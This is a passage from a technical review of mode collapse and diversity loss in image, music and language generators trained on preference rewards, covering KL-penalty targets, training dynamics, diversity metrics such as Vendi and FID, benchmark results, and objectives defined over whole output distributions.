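The forward penalty concentrates more probability on the best output than the reverse penalty does at β = 0.1, and less at β = 0.01. It softens the most extreme ratios because probability no longer grows exponentially with reward. But the distribution still collapses when β is small enough, and the ratios between equally good outputs stay unchanged, as they do under the reverse penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues add that some GRPO implementations may have estimated the forward divergence when their developers meant to use the reverse one. The strength of the penalty relative to the gaps in reward matters more than its direction.

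### Does keeping every output possible prevent collapse?

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, argue formally that a KL penalty makes collapse impossible for a language model they train to produce deceptive errors in mathematics. Both factors in p_ref(x)·e^(r(x)/β) are positive for any output the reference model can produce, so the target distribution gives every such output a positive probability. They conclude that the generator cannot collapse to a deterministic distribution or to one that excludes most outputs.

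The algebra is correct, but a positive probability can be too small to matter. At β = 0.01, outputs 1 and 2 in the example have a combined probability of 0.04%, so someone who asks for twenty outputs has less than a 1% chance of seeing either. When one output is 10⁴³ times as likely as another, nobody will ever see the rarer one. Juneja and colleagues also note that the target concentrates near the highest rewards as the penalty weight approaches zero.

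This also explains how Korbak and Perez can credit the KL penalty with avoiding collapse while GX-Chen and colleagues describe the penalised objective as designed to produce it. They agree on the formula for the target. The penalty does rule out a distribution with all its mass on one output, but it rules out a nearly identical one only if β is large enough. To keep two equally common outputs within a factor R of each other, β has to satisfy

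β ≥ Δr / log R

For a gap of 0.1 and a factor of 10, β must be at least 0.043. A penalty can therefore work well in practice. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, adding one prevented the collapse under PickScore with little loss of reward.

### Collapse during training

The target describes where training would end if it ran perfectly. One experiment suggests generators can collapse even when the target doesn't require it. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They used several random seeds and penalty weights from 0.001 upwards. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing only one of the two numbers.

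They attribute this to the reference model, which favoured 1, and most of the runs did settle on 1. But with equal rewards, the target keeps the reference model's ratio between the two numbers, so it can't turn a moderate preference for 1 into a near-certainty or explain why some runs would settle on 2. Something in the training process must have added to the imbalance.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a mechanism. They consider a simple model that gives each possible output i an adjustable number zᵢ, with probabilities pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zₖ). The derivative of the average reward with respect to zᵢ is

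pᵢ·(rᵢ − r̄) = pᵢ·aᵢ

where r̄ is the current average reward and aᵢ is the advantage of output i over it. The factor pᵢ is there because training learns from the generator's own samples, so an output that is twice as common contributes twice as many updates. If training follows this gradient in very small steps, the ratio of two outputs changes at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ·aᵢ − pⱼ·aⱼ

Suppose that A and B are equally good outputs with a reward of 1, that all other outputs are failures with a reward of 0, and that the generator starts with 60% A, 30% B and 10% failures. The average reward is 0.9, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.1. But the push on each output is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.06 for A and 0.03 for B. A therefore pulls ahead, and its push grows further relative to B's. If we treat the failures as a single output and solve the equation, the ratio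 of A to B rises from 2 to about 4 when failures have fallen to 1%, 10 at 0.1%, and 30 at 0.01%. This shift from B to A doesn't raise the reward, since both outputs earn 1.

Sinha and colleagues describe the divergence as exponential and irreversible, and as independent of the optimisation algorithm. That goes too far. In the example, the advantages shrink as the failures disappear, so the ratio eventually grows only with the square root of training time. The effect also reverses for outputs that score below average, where the more common one loses probability faster. And it depends on the algorithm. A natural-gradient method, which corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the distribution, removes the factor pᵢ. The log-ratio then changes at the rate rᵢ − rⱼ, which is zero for equally good outputs. (The paper's abstract describes this simpler rule, although its theorem proves the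 other one.)

A KL penalty opposes this drift. It replaces the reward rᵢ with rᵢ − β·log(pᵢ / p_ref,i), so an output scores lower if it has become more common than it was under the reference model. In this simple model, training therefore returns to the target if it runs long enough. But when β is 0.001 and A has become ten times too common relative to B, their penalised rewards differ by only 0.0023. Training may well end long before such a small difference has undone the drift. Sinha and colleagues similarly describe the penalty as opposing collapse without removing its cause.

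Their clearest experiment separates how good an outcome is from how easy it is to reach. An agent moves through a small grid to one of two end points, A or B, which have equal rewards. There are 35 paths to A and 7 to B, so an agent that used all the paths equally often would reach B one time in six. With GRPO, the agent reached both end points early in training, then went almost entirely to A, even with an entropy bonus to encourage variety. It kept reaching both when the team divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group. They call this correction inverse probability scaling.

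The mechanism fits the experiment with 1 and 2 well. While the model still makes formatting errors, both numbers have a positive advantage, and the more common one gains faster, so chance differences early in a run could put 2 ahead. GX-Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. A large network also shares its weights across all outputs, so it won't follow the simple equation exactly.

There is less evidence for image generators. When Flow-GRPO collapsed under PickScore without a KL penalty, different kinds of image received different scores, so the optimum and the learning dynamics both pushed toward fewer kinds. One could separate the two effects by training an image generator on a pass/fail reward that photographs and drawings pass equally often, and tracking the ratio between them. An optimal model could keep the original ratio, so if the more common style steadily gained share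 in run after run, the learning dynamics would have to be the cause.

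## How diversity is measured, and how much of it preference training removes

A generative model can lack variety in three ways, and researchers need to measure all three because a measure of one can miss the others. Outputs may vary little within a prompt, so that every request for a dog on the moon returns nearly the same picture. They may vary little across prompts, so that dogs, castles and portraits all have the same lighting and glossy finish. Even outputs that differ a good deal from one another may fail to cover a reference distribution, for example if they never include a charcoal drawing although the training data held thousands.

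Variety within and across prompts adds up to the total. If e is the embedding of an output and c is its prompt, then over many prompts

Var(e) = E[ Var(e | c) ] + Var( E[e | c] )

The total variance of a generator's outputs is the average variance among outputs for the same prompt plus the variance between the average outputs of different prompts. If a generator produces one fixed picture per prompt, the first term is zero, but the second can be as large as it was before the collapse. If differences between prompts make up 90% of the variance in a test set, complete collapse within every prompt lowers the total by only 10%. A researcher who pools one image from each of a thousand prompts could easily overlook that drop.

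### Average distance between outputs

The simplest measure takes n outputs, usually for one prompt, and averages the distance between every two of them:

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σᵢ<ⱼ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The choice of distance d determines which differences count. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings. LPIPS passes two images through an image-recognition network and takes a weighted sum of the differences between their features at several layers, so it responds to texture and local detail as well as to content. *It's Never Too Late* (2026), which searches for starting noise that makes a collapsed generator's outputs varied again, uses a version of LPIPS with five blocks of layers from the network VGG16. DreamSim starts from pretrained image features and adjusts them to match people's judgements of which images look alike.

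The mean distance between outputs detects severe collapse well but partial collapse poorly. If a generator makes K equally common kinds of picture, with a distance of 0 within a kind and 1 between kinds, the expected distance between two outputs is 1 − 1/K. A fall from 100 kinds to 10 therefore lowers the measure only from 0.99 to 0.90. The mean also doesn't show how the outputs are grouped, so two pairs of duplicates can have the same mean distance as four pictures that all differ moderately.

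### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng introduced a measure in *The Vendi Score* (2022) that does distinguish those two cases. It starts from a matrix K of similarities between n outputs, with 1 on the diagonal, and uses the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n:

Vendi = exp( −Σᵢ λᵢ·log λᵢ )

The eigenvalues of K/n add up to 1, so they can be treated as probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy. For four identical images, every entry of K/n is 1/4, the eigenvalues are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is e⁰ = 1. Two pairs of duplicates, with no similarity between the pairs, give eigenvalues of 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, and a score of 2. Four images with no similarity to one another give four eigenvalues of 1/4 and a score of 4.

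| Four images | Mean cosine distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| Two pairs of duplicates | 0.67 | 2 |
| Every two have a similarity of 1/3 | 0.67 | 3.46 |
| Every two have a similarity of 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| No similarity | 1 | 4 |

The paper on DRAGON, the music-training method of Bai and colleagues, prints the formula with the eigenvalues of K instead of K/n. That version gives 1/256 for four identical items, 1/16 for two pairs and 1 for four distinct items. These values still rank the three sets correctly by diversity, but they are no longer effective numbers of items. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) gives the correct form.

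A Vendi score can't exceed the number of outputs in the set, so only scores from sets of equal size are comparable. Small sets can also hide a loss of diversity. If a generator makes 100 equally common kinds of picture, five samples contain 4.9 different kinds on average. If it makes only 10, they contain 4.1. Five images per prompt are enough to detect a collapse to one or two kinds, but detecting a drop from 100 kinds to 10 would take many prompts or many more images per prompt.

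The Vendi score and mean similarity often agree. *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026) computed both for 161 checkpoints of microscope-image generators and found a correlation of 0.98 in absolute value. Those generators were not trained on human preferences, but a similar overlap is likely elsewhere because both measures summarise the same matrix of similarities, so reporting both adds little independent evidence.

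### Fréchet distances to a reference set

FID compares a set of generated images with a set of reference images, often real photographs. It summarises each set of embeddings by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, then computes the Fréchet distance between two Gaussian distributions with those parameters:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2·(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2) )

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FAD applies the same formula to audio embeddings. FID usually uses Inception as its encoder, an older network trained to classify photographs. FD-DINOv2 replaces Inception with DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels.

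Here too the DRAGON paper has a misprint. It adds the cross term, where the correct formula subtracts it twice. In one dimension, the correct formula reduces to

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

which is zero when the two distributions match. The printed version gives (μ₁ − μ₂)² + σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₁σ₂. For a fixed reference, that is smallest when the generator's standard deviation is zero, so anyone who trained on the formula as printed would be rewarding mode collapse.

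Even when computed correctly, FID doesn't measure diversity alone. A rise in FID can mean that the outputs have become more alike, less realistic, or different in style. FID also uses only the means and covariances of the image embeddings, so it doesn't show whether the images are of many kinds or just two widely separated ones. If researchers pool images from many prompts, collapse within each prompt may barely change FID, because most of the covariance comes from differences between prompts.

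Small samples also bias the distance in favour of less varied generators. For example, if generator and reference embeddings have identical distributions, with 512 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each, the true distance is zero. But a sample of 360 generated embeddings varies in at most 359 directions around its mean, so its covariance matrix has zero variance in the other 153. The expected distance is therefore above 160, even if the reference statistics are exact. It is smallest when the generator's spread is at least 16% below the reference's.

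These dimensions come from Bai and colleagues, who evaluate FAD on subsets of 40 clips. Their CLAP audio encoder produces nine 512-dimensional embeddings per clip, or 360 embeddings per subset. The bias is smaller than in the example because real embeddings vary mostly in fewer than 512 directions. Bai and colleagues also compare all generators on the same subsets, so much of the bias cancels, but the part that depends on each generator's own spread remains.

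### Precision and recall

Precision and recall separate realism from coverage. A common version draws a sphere around each generated embedding, with a radius that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other generated embeddings. Recall is the share of reference embeddings that fall inside at least one of these spheres:

recall = (1/m) · Σⱼ [ yⱼ lies inside the sphere of some xᵢ ]

The yⱼ are the m reference embeddings, the xᵢ are the generated ones, and each bracket is 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Precision swaps the two sets, so it is the share of generated embeddings that fall within the reference set's spheres. Jena and colleagues measured recall with k = 10 and used the original generator's images as the reference, a suitable choice for measuring what fine-tuning removed.

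Recall does not measure how often the generator makes each kind of output. If 950 of 1,000 images are near copies of one another and the other 50 are scattered, those 50 have distant neighbours, so the spheres around them are large and can cover much of the reference set. Recall may then stay high even though a user who asks for a picture will nearly always get almost the same one.

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment* (2023) reports that, with good encoders, recall and the related measure coverage correlated fairly strongly with how often people mistook generated images for real ones, which suggests that they measure more than diversity. The paper instead uses Vendi scores with DINOv2, computed separately for each class of object, because these had no such correlation. This check is sensible, but a correlation alone doesn't prove that a measure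 captures more than diversity, since better generators could be both more realistic and more varied.

### Spectral Distance

A preference-tuned generator is supposed to differ from the original. If people dislike murky colours and training removes them, FID and recall count the change as a loss even when the new images are just as varied. Jena and colleagues designed Spectral Distance to avoid this. It compares only the eigenvalues of the two covariance matrices, sorted by size:

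SD = Σᵢ (λᵢ⁽¹⁾ − λᵢ⁽²⁾)²

log SD = Σᵢ (log λᵢ⁽¹⁾ − log λᵢ⁽²⁾)²

Each eigenvalue is the variance along one of the embeddings' main directions of variation. Shifting or rotating all the embeddings together doesn't change the eigenvalues, so it doesn't affect the Spectral Distance. In an illustration with two generators, the first has the right mean but too little spread, and the second has the right spread but its distribution is shifted and rotated. The first scores better on FID, and the second scores better on Spectral Distance.

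That tolerance is also the measure's main weakness. A generator that used to vary its subjects' poses and now varies only the colour of the background can have the same eigenvalues as before, and so a distance of zero. The measure also penalises a gain in variety as much as a loss, because it has no sign.

The two forms weight changes in the eigenvalues differently. A fall from 10 to 9 adds 1 to the ordinary distance and 0.01 to the log form, while a fall from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 0.008 to the ordinary distance but 5.3 to the log form. The log form can therefore depend heavily on directions in which the images hardly vary. It also needs a large sample. Jena and colleagues made 50 images for each of 40 prompts, or 2,000 in all, and used Inception embeddings with 2,048 dimensions. At least 49 eigenvalues of such a sample are zero, and their logarithms are undefined, so an implementation has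 to drop them or add a small constant.

### When a higher score does not mean more variety

All of these measures count any difference the encoder detects, including noise and artefacts. Suppose a generator makes four copies of one picture, each with different grain and a different mangled hand, and these faults shift each embedding by half its length in an unrelated direction. Any two copies then have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the Vendi score is 1.8 instead of 1. Such faults can inflate diversity scores after preference training because hacked generators often produce them, like the high-frequency noise in images from ReFL and DRaFT.

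A Vendi score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores from the same encoder, because some encoders give even unrelated pictures a fairly high similarity. If that similarity is 0.8, a set of four entirely different pictures also scores 1.8.

Changing the encoder can reverse a result. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a music generator to reduce FAD, measured with embeddings from the generator's own audio autoencoder. The tuned generator beat the original on that measure in 70.5% of test subsets. With CLAP embeddings and the same reference collection, it beat the original in only 1.0%.

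A generator can also get a high score without much real variety by producing duplicates. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) examined variants of the measure that weight common and rare items differently. Across a set of image generators, high diversity scores on the variant that depends only on the largest eigenvalue coincided with signs of memorisation. The paper concludes that the high-scoring generators were producing large groups of samples around their training images.

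Encoders can also fail to capture variety that matters. In the microscopy study, correlations between measures late in training suggested a collapse in texture that standard measures had not detected. In artistic images, a similar collapse might remove brushwork or film grain, which an encoder trained to recognise objects may represent poorly because such details do little to help identify objects.

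### What people notice

The natural test of diversity is to show people two sets of images and ask which is more varied. *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (2024), an early study of this kind, collected 900 annotations from people in five countries. They chose a generator guided towards a higher Vendi score as closer to real photographs in diversity 1.44 times as often as they chose the ordinary generator. According to the paper, laying out the task differently might change the results.

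Albuquerque and colleagues showed how much the task affects human judgments of diversity. They used 10 concept-attribute pairs to build sets of images that could be compared with a known correct answer. Some sets kept the concept fixed and varied the attribute, while others kept the attribute fixed and varied the concept. Annotators compared two sets at a time and could answer left, right, equal or unable to say. The table shows how often they chose the intended answer.

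| Question | Sets of 4 images | Sets of 8 images |
|---|---|---|
| Which set is more diverse? | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Which is more diverse in the named attribute? | 82.5% | 53.3% |
| The same, after counting the variants in each set | – | 77.9% |

The paper describes the first row as chance-level accuracy. The intended answer depended only on the attribute, so a person who chose a set with many kinds of object had a good reason but got no credit. The experiment shows that "more diverse" is too vague a question and that people find it hard to keep track of eight images without counting, but it doesn't show that they can't perceive variety.

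With the improved task, annotators agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.8). The team then compared five image generators on 86 pairs of concept and attribute, such as apples and colour, and checked how well the Vendi score predicted people's answers. Excluding ties, the score was higher for the set that people found more varied about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to about 80% in the quarter of cases where people had counted at least five more variants in one set than in the other. Specifying the attribute to the encoder did not significantly improve accuracy.

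An accuracy of 65% is too low to trust for a single prompt, but it can be enough to compare generators over many prompts. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 86 comparisons would be right more than 99% of the time. They aren't fully independent, because an encoder that ignores texture ignores it for every prompt. Still, none of the encoders the team used to rank the generators reversed a significant human result.

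Narrower measures can agree better with people's judgements. *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) asked 25 people which of two group pictures had less similar faces. Over 22 pairs, the mean similarity of face embeddings had a correlation of 0.91 with their judgements. The task was probably easy, because one picture in each pair came from a generator trained to make faces differ. *T-DIG* (2026) computes a Vendi score from a similarity measure that takes a named aspect, such as lighting or pose, as an input. The measure was trained on human judgements, so it may succeed where simply giving the aspect to a general encoder did not. Testing it on Albuquerque and colleagues' sets would show whether it does.

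### DivGenBench

Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench to measure the loss of diversity from preference training. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four separately scored dimensions. Each prompt names the attribute the model should generate. One is for an elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows, and another is for a fire hydrant in the Rococo style.

- Identity: the average cosine similarity between face embeddings over all pairs of generated portraits. Lower is more varied.
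- Style: coverage of WikiArt, a collection of paintings. For each generated image, the benchmark finds the most similar painting and counts how many different paintings it finds in this way. It then estimates the share of the collection that an unlimited number of images would reach, and divides by the same estimate for real paintings. A score of 1 would match real art.
- Layout: 1 minus the average overlap between the positions of objects in different images for the same prompt, such as "three boats on a clean white background".
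- Tone: the sum of the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across images.

Only the layout score measures variety among images made from the same prompt. The identity and tone scores measure variety across prompts, and the style score measures coverage. A generator that followed every instruction but always drew the same picture for a given prompt could do well on those three. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether a generator can still make different things when a user explicitly asks for them.

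The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev before and after training on HPS alone, and on HPS combined with CLIP similarity. SRPO backpropagates through the reward. D²-Align, the team's own method, adds a learned correction to the reward.

| Generator | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
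| Flow-GRPO, HPS | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO, HPS | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align, HPS | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS + CLIP | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS + CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| SRPO, HPS + CLIP | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 |
| D²-Align, HPS + CLIP | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.631 | 0.418 |

Flow-GRPO with HPS lost the most diversity. Its style coverage fell by 75%, its tonal variety by 59% and its layout variety by 31%. DanceGRPO reached almost the same HPS but lost only 27% of its style coverage, so the final reward doesn't determine how much diversity is left. Flow-GRPO's settings came from a configuration for PickScore, so a version tuned for HPS might have lost less.

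The losses also differ between dimensions of diversity. With CLIP similarity added to the reward, both GRPO methods made faces at least as varied as the original model's but still covered far fewer styles than it did. DanceGRPO covered even fewer styles than it had with HPS alone. A single average over the four dimensions would hide these differences.

SRPO's better results are weak evidence about backpropagation in general, because its training did not raise HPS. D²-Align did better than the original generator on all four scores. Part of the reason may be that it follows prompts more closely, as its higher CLIP similarity suggests. When the prompts describe varied things, a generator that follows them more closely will produce more varied images.

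Some diversity scores also rise when a generator makes mistakes. The layout score matches objects between two images and divides their total overlap by the larger number of objects. If one image has two boats and another has four, their similarity can't exceed 0.5, even if two of the boats match perfectly. When a prompt asks for a specific number of objects, a generator that miscounts therefore appears to produce more varied layouts.

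The measured losses in diversity are also large enough for people to see. Chen and colleagues asked 20 evaluators to look at 80 sets of images and choose the generator that best showed the requested variety without repeating itself. For tone, they chose the original FLUX.1-dev 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, they chose FLUX.1-dev 18.2% of the time and Flow-GRPO 8.6%. The question combined following instructions with avoiding repetition, so the answers don't separate the two.

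### Other measurements on image generators

The first reports of collapse in image generators, including the one from the original 2023 DRaFT experiments, relied on looking at samples. Jena and colleagues later saw the same collapse in SDXL after DRaFT training on PickScore. Six pictures of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, made from different seeds, lacked the original model's variety of poses and backgrounds.

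Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for ReFL in *ImageReFL*. To measure variety within a prompt, they generated five images for each of 400 prompts and averaged the cosine distance between the DINO embeddings of images from the same prompt. When they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS, this distance fell as the reward rose. Their tables leave out the models before fine-tuning, so they don't show how much diversity was lost in total. The tables do compare ordinary ReFL with ImageReFL, a variant that uses the original model for the early denoising steps. Twenty people also judged which of the two produced more varied rows of images.

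| Generator and reward | DINO distance, ReFL | DINO distance, ImageReFL | ImageReFL's win rate for diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, HPS | 0.172 | 0.220 | 74.0% |
| SD 1.5, PickScore | 0.179 | 0.217 | 74.1% |
| SDXL, HPS | 0.153 | 0.212 | 68.5% |
| SDXL, PickScore | 0.122 | 0.209 | 77.3% |

People and the embedding distance always agreed on which method was more diverse, but a larger difference in distance did not always mean that people favoured the method more often. ImageReFL's distance was 38% greater on SDXL with HPS and 21% greater on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, yet people favoured it less often on SDXL.

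The other measures in the study sometimes gave conflicting results. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, Sorokin and colleagues also tried a sampling method from Jena and colleagues that blends the original and tuned models. Compared with ordinary ReFL, it raised the DINO distance from 0.179 to 0.229 and improved log Spectral Distance from 0.083 to 0.069, but worsened ordinary Spectral Distance from 0.0188 to 0.0200. Both spectral measures compare the spread of generated images with that of real photographs from the COCO dataset, not with that of the untrained generator's images, so they don't directly measure how much variety training removed.

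*Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) provides some evidence of the same kind for DPO. It tracked LPIPS distance and the variance of DINO embeddings during training. Both stayed lower under standard DPO than under the method it proposes, and the gap widened over time. This comparison shows that the form of the DPO objective affects variety, but measuring how much variety DPO removed would require a comparison with the generator before training.

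These studies are good evidence that strong optimisation on HPS or PickScore makes image generators' output less diverse, but they don't support a single figure for the loss. The best measured cases range from the 13% drop in layout variety under DanceGRPO to the 75% drop in style coverage under Flow-GRPO. All of them come from research training runs on image generators, so losses in commercial image, video and music generators could be larger or smaller.

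### Collapse in language models

Results for language models are also mixed. Skobelev and colleagues review work by Kirk and colleagues, who found that RLHF reduced variety within and across prompts when models summarised texts, but found no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. They also cite *Where Does Output Diversity Collapse in Post-Training?*, in which Karouzos, Tan and Aletras found that diversity fell most during supervised fine-tuning in some model families and during DPO in others.

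In *What Is Lost in Post-Training*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) examine whether a model that has stopped giving an answer by default can still give it on request. They fine-tuned language models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, using questions on which both sides are reasonable. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. Supervised fine-tuning soon led the models to choose the trained side on nearly all new questions. Further training also made them worse at taking the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to.

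In most of these failures, the models could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Training them only to recognise matching answers restored much of the lost ability and left their default answers mostly unchanged. This suggests that a narrow default and an inability to follow other requests are partly separate problems. DivGenBench found a similar inability to follow requests in image generation, where its GRPO-trained generators produced images with similar tones even when prompts asked for different ones. It is an open question whether similar training would help image generators.

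### Generators that are too varied

More variety isn't always better. If people answer a question with A or B equally often, and a model gives A, B, C and D a quarter of the time each, the model is more varied than people are, but half of its answers are ones that nobody gives. Skobelev and colleagues call this over-dispersion. They measure it with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

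C(p) = Σₐ p(a)²

R = C(model) / C(target)

In the example, C is 1/4 for the model and 1/2 for people, so R is 0.5. Values of R below 1 mean over-dispersion, and values above 1 mean collapse. For answers that never match exactly, such as computer programs, the team replaces matching with a similarity score between 0 and 1. C is then the average similarity of two outputs.

They tested four small instruction-tuned language models, two from the Gemma family and two from Qwen, on questions from three large opinion surveys. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where a ratio above 1 means the model's answers were less varied than people's. The fourth was close to 1. On programming problems, the median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models wrote programs that differed more from one another than accepted human solutions did, while both Gemma models wrote programs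 that differed less.

Supervised fine-tuning on human answers raised ratios that were below 1 and lowered those above it. With more than about 3,000 survey answers, every combination of model and survey had a median within 10% of 1. Training on fewer answers could move the ratio further from 1. For the model that started closest to 1, the ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before it moved back towards 1.

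The programming result has the same problem as noisy images. Skobelev and colleagues compared the models' programs with accepted human solutions, but required the models' programs only to be valid Python, not to be correct. Some of the extra variety may therefore consist of different mistakes. Comparing only correct programs would show how much useful variety the models had.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect supervised fine-tuning to help. The paper proves that

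|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the target distribution and q is the model. Supervised fine-tuning reduces this KL divergence, so with enough data the model's variety has to approach the target's. The guarantee is weak for rich distributions, though. If the target has 100 equally likely answers and the divergence is only 0.01, the bound ensures an effective number of just 9 answers. The models in the experiments did much better than a bound like this requires.

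Fine-tuning of this kind calibrates a model only to the mix of examples it is trained on. The surveys supplied thousands of answers from a known population, and the models learned to match the spread of those answers. Dierking and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning, but their examples all took one side, and the result was collapse. For an image generator, developers would have to decide how often a request for a dog should produce a photograph, a watercolour or a cartoon, and then collect examples in those proportions.

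## Objectives that depend on the whole output distribution

Suppose developers want requests for a picture of a dog to return 60% photographs, 30% watercolours and 10% cartoons. No fixed method of scoring each picture separately can make that mixture the only one with the highest average score. If photographs score highest, a generator that makes only photographs does better. If all three kinds score the same, the mixture ties with every other mixture, including 100% cartoons.

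The problem is that expected reward is linear in the generator's distribution. If F(p) = Σ p(x)·r(x), and someone draws half the outputs from generator p and half from generator q, then

F(½p + ½q) = ½·F(p) + ½·F(q)

A combination of two generators therefore never scores higher than the better one alone under a linear objective, but it can under a nonlinear one. Bai and colleagues write the general problem as maximising a reward whose input is the generator's whole distribution, with the average of per-sample scores as a special case.

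The KL penalty is itself nonlinear, which gives the standard objective more flexibility than the reward alone. Its target distribution is proportional to p_ref(x)·e^(r(x)/β), so a developer who wants a distribution q can set

r(x) = β·log[ q(x) / p_ref(x) ]

and the target becomes q. This reward is fixed in advance, but it requires knowing how often the reference model produces each kind of output for each prompt. Adding a second reward for quality would also shift the mixture again, toward whichever kinds score higher.

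### Some objectives that are not averages

In the table, k stands for a kind of output, such as watercolours, and pₖ for its share of the generator's outputs.

| Objective | Formula | Highest when |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −Σ p(x)·log p(x) | All outputs are equally common |
| Closeness to a distribution q | −Σ (p(x) − q(x))² | p equals q |
| Coverage: expected number of kinds among n outputs | Σₖ [1 − (1 − pₖ)ⁿ] | All kinds are equally common (n > 1) |
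| Upper tail | Mean score of the best 10% of outputs | At least 10% of outputs have the top score |
| Lower tail | Mean score of the worst 10% of outputs | Every output has the top score |

FID and the Vendi score also depend on many outputs together. Unlike the others, the two tail measures don't reward variety, because a generator that always makes the single highest-scoring picture is optimal on both. They change which part of the score range training optimizes, so any variety has to come from a penalty or another term in the objective.

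### Turning an objective into a reward

Fine-tuning methods need a score for each output, but F gives only one number for the whole generator. A derivative supplies the missing scores. If a small amount of probability ε moves from output b to output a, F changes by about

ε·[g(a) − g(b)], where g(x) = ∂F/∂p(x)

The function g is the first variation of F at p. It measures how much F increases when x becomes slightly more common, given what the generator already produces. If F is an average score, g(x) equals r(x) for every p, but if F is nonlinear, g changes with p.

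Coverage is a simple example. Suppose users see four pictures at a time (n = 4). The derivative for kind k is then 4·(1 − pₖ)³. With 60% photographs, 30% watercolours and 10% cartoons, this gives 0.26 for a photograph, 1.37 for a watercolour and 2.92 for a cartoon. The reward for a cartoon is about 11 times that for a photograph because the other three pictures seldom include a cartoon. This reward would drop if cartoons became common.

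The same calculation works for a quality score plus an entropy bonus of weight λ:

F(p) = Σ p(x)·r(x) − λ·Σ p(x)·log p(x)

Differentiating with respect to p(x) gives

g(x) = r(x) − λ·log p(x) − λ

The final λ is the same for every output, so it can be dropped. This leaves the ordinary score plus a bonus for rarity. An output that becomes ten times as common loses 2.3λ of reward. At the optimum, no small shift of probability between outputs can improve the objective, so g has the same value everywhere, which gives p(x) proportional to e^(r(x)/λ).

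A generator with only two possible outputs, A and B, illustrates how training gets there. A scores 0.9, B scores 0.8, λ is 0.1, and the generator starts by producing A 90% of the time. Each step computes g for the current generator and uses it as the reward, with a KL penalty of weight η = 0.2 for moving away from that generator. The new probabilities are proportional to p(x)·e^(g(x)/η).

| Step | Share of A | Share of B | Reward for A | Reward for B |
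|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.911 | 1.030 |
| 1 | 83.2% | 16.8% | 0.918 | 0.978 |
| 2 | 78.6% | 21.4% | 0.924 | 0.954 |
| 3 | 75.9% | 24.1% | 0.928 | 0.942 |
| Limit | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.931 | 0.931 |

B has the lower quality score but starts with the higher reward because it is rare. As it becomes more common, its advantage shrinks, and training settles where the two rewards are equal. This happens only if the reward is recomputed during training. If the rewards from the first row stayed fixed, B would keep gaining and reach 98% after ten steps.

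Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, derive the same rarity bonus for language models whose answers can be counted. In a group of G samples, they estimate p(x) as the share of samples that give answer x, so the reward is −log(count/G). Other researchers had already used this rule as a heuristic. If entropy is replaced with the chance that two answers differ, the reward becomes 1 − count/G. Mohri and colleagues recommend this version as potentially more stable, on the grounds that the logarithm can become very large for unique answers. In a group of eight, however, the logarithmic reward never exceeds log 8, or about 2.1. Their language-model experiments don't show which diversity reward works better, because they test a different objective, agreement between answers to rephrased questions.

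### Flow Density Control

The two-output example is a small version of a general algorithm for flow and diffusion models. De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Density Control*, start from any objective of the form

G(p) = F(p) − β·D(p, p_ref)

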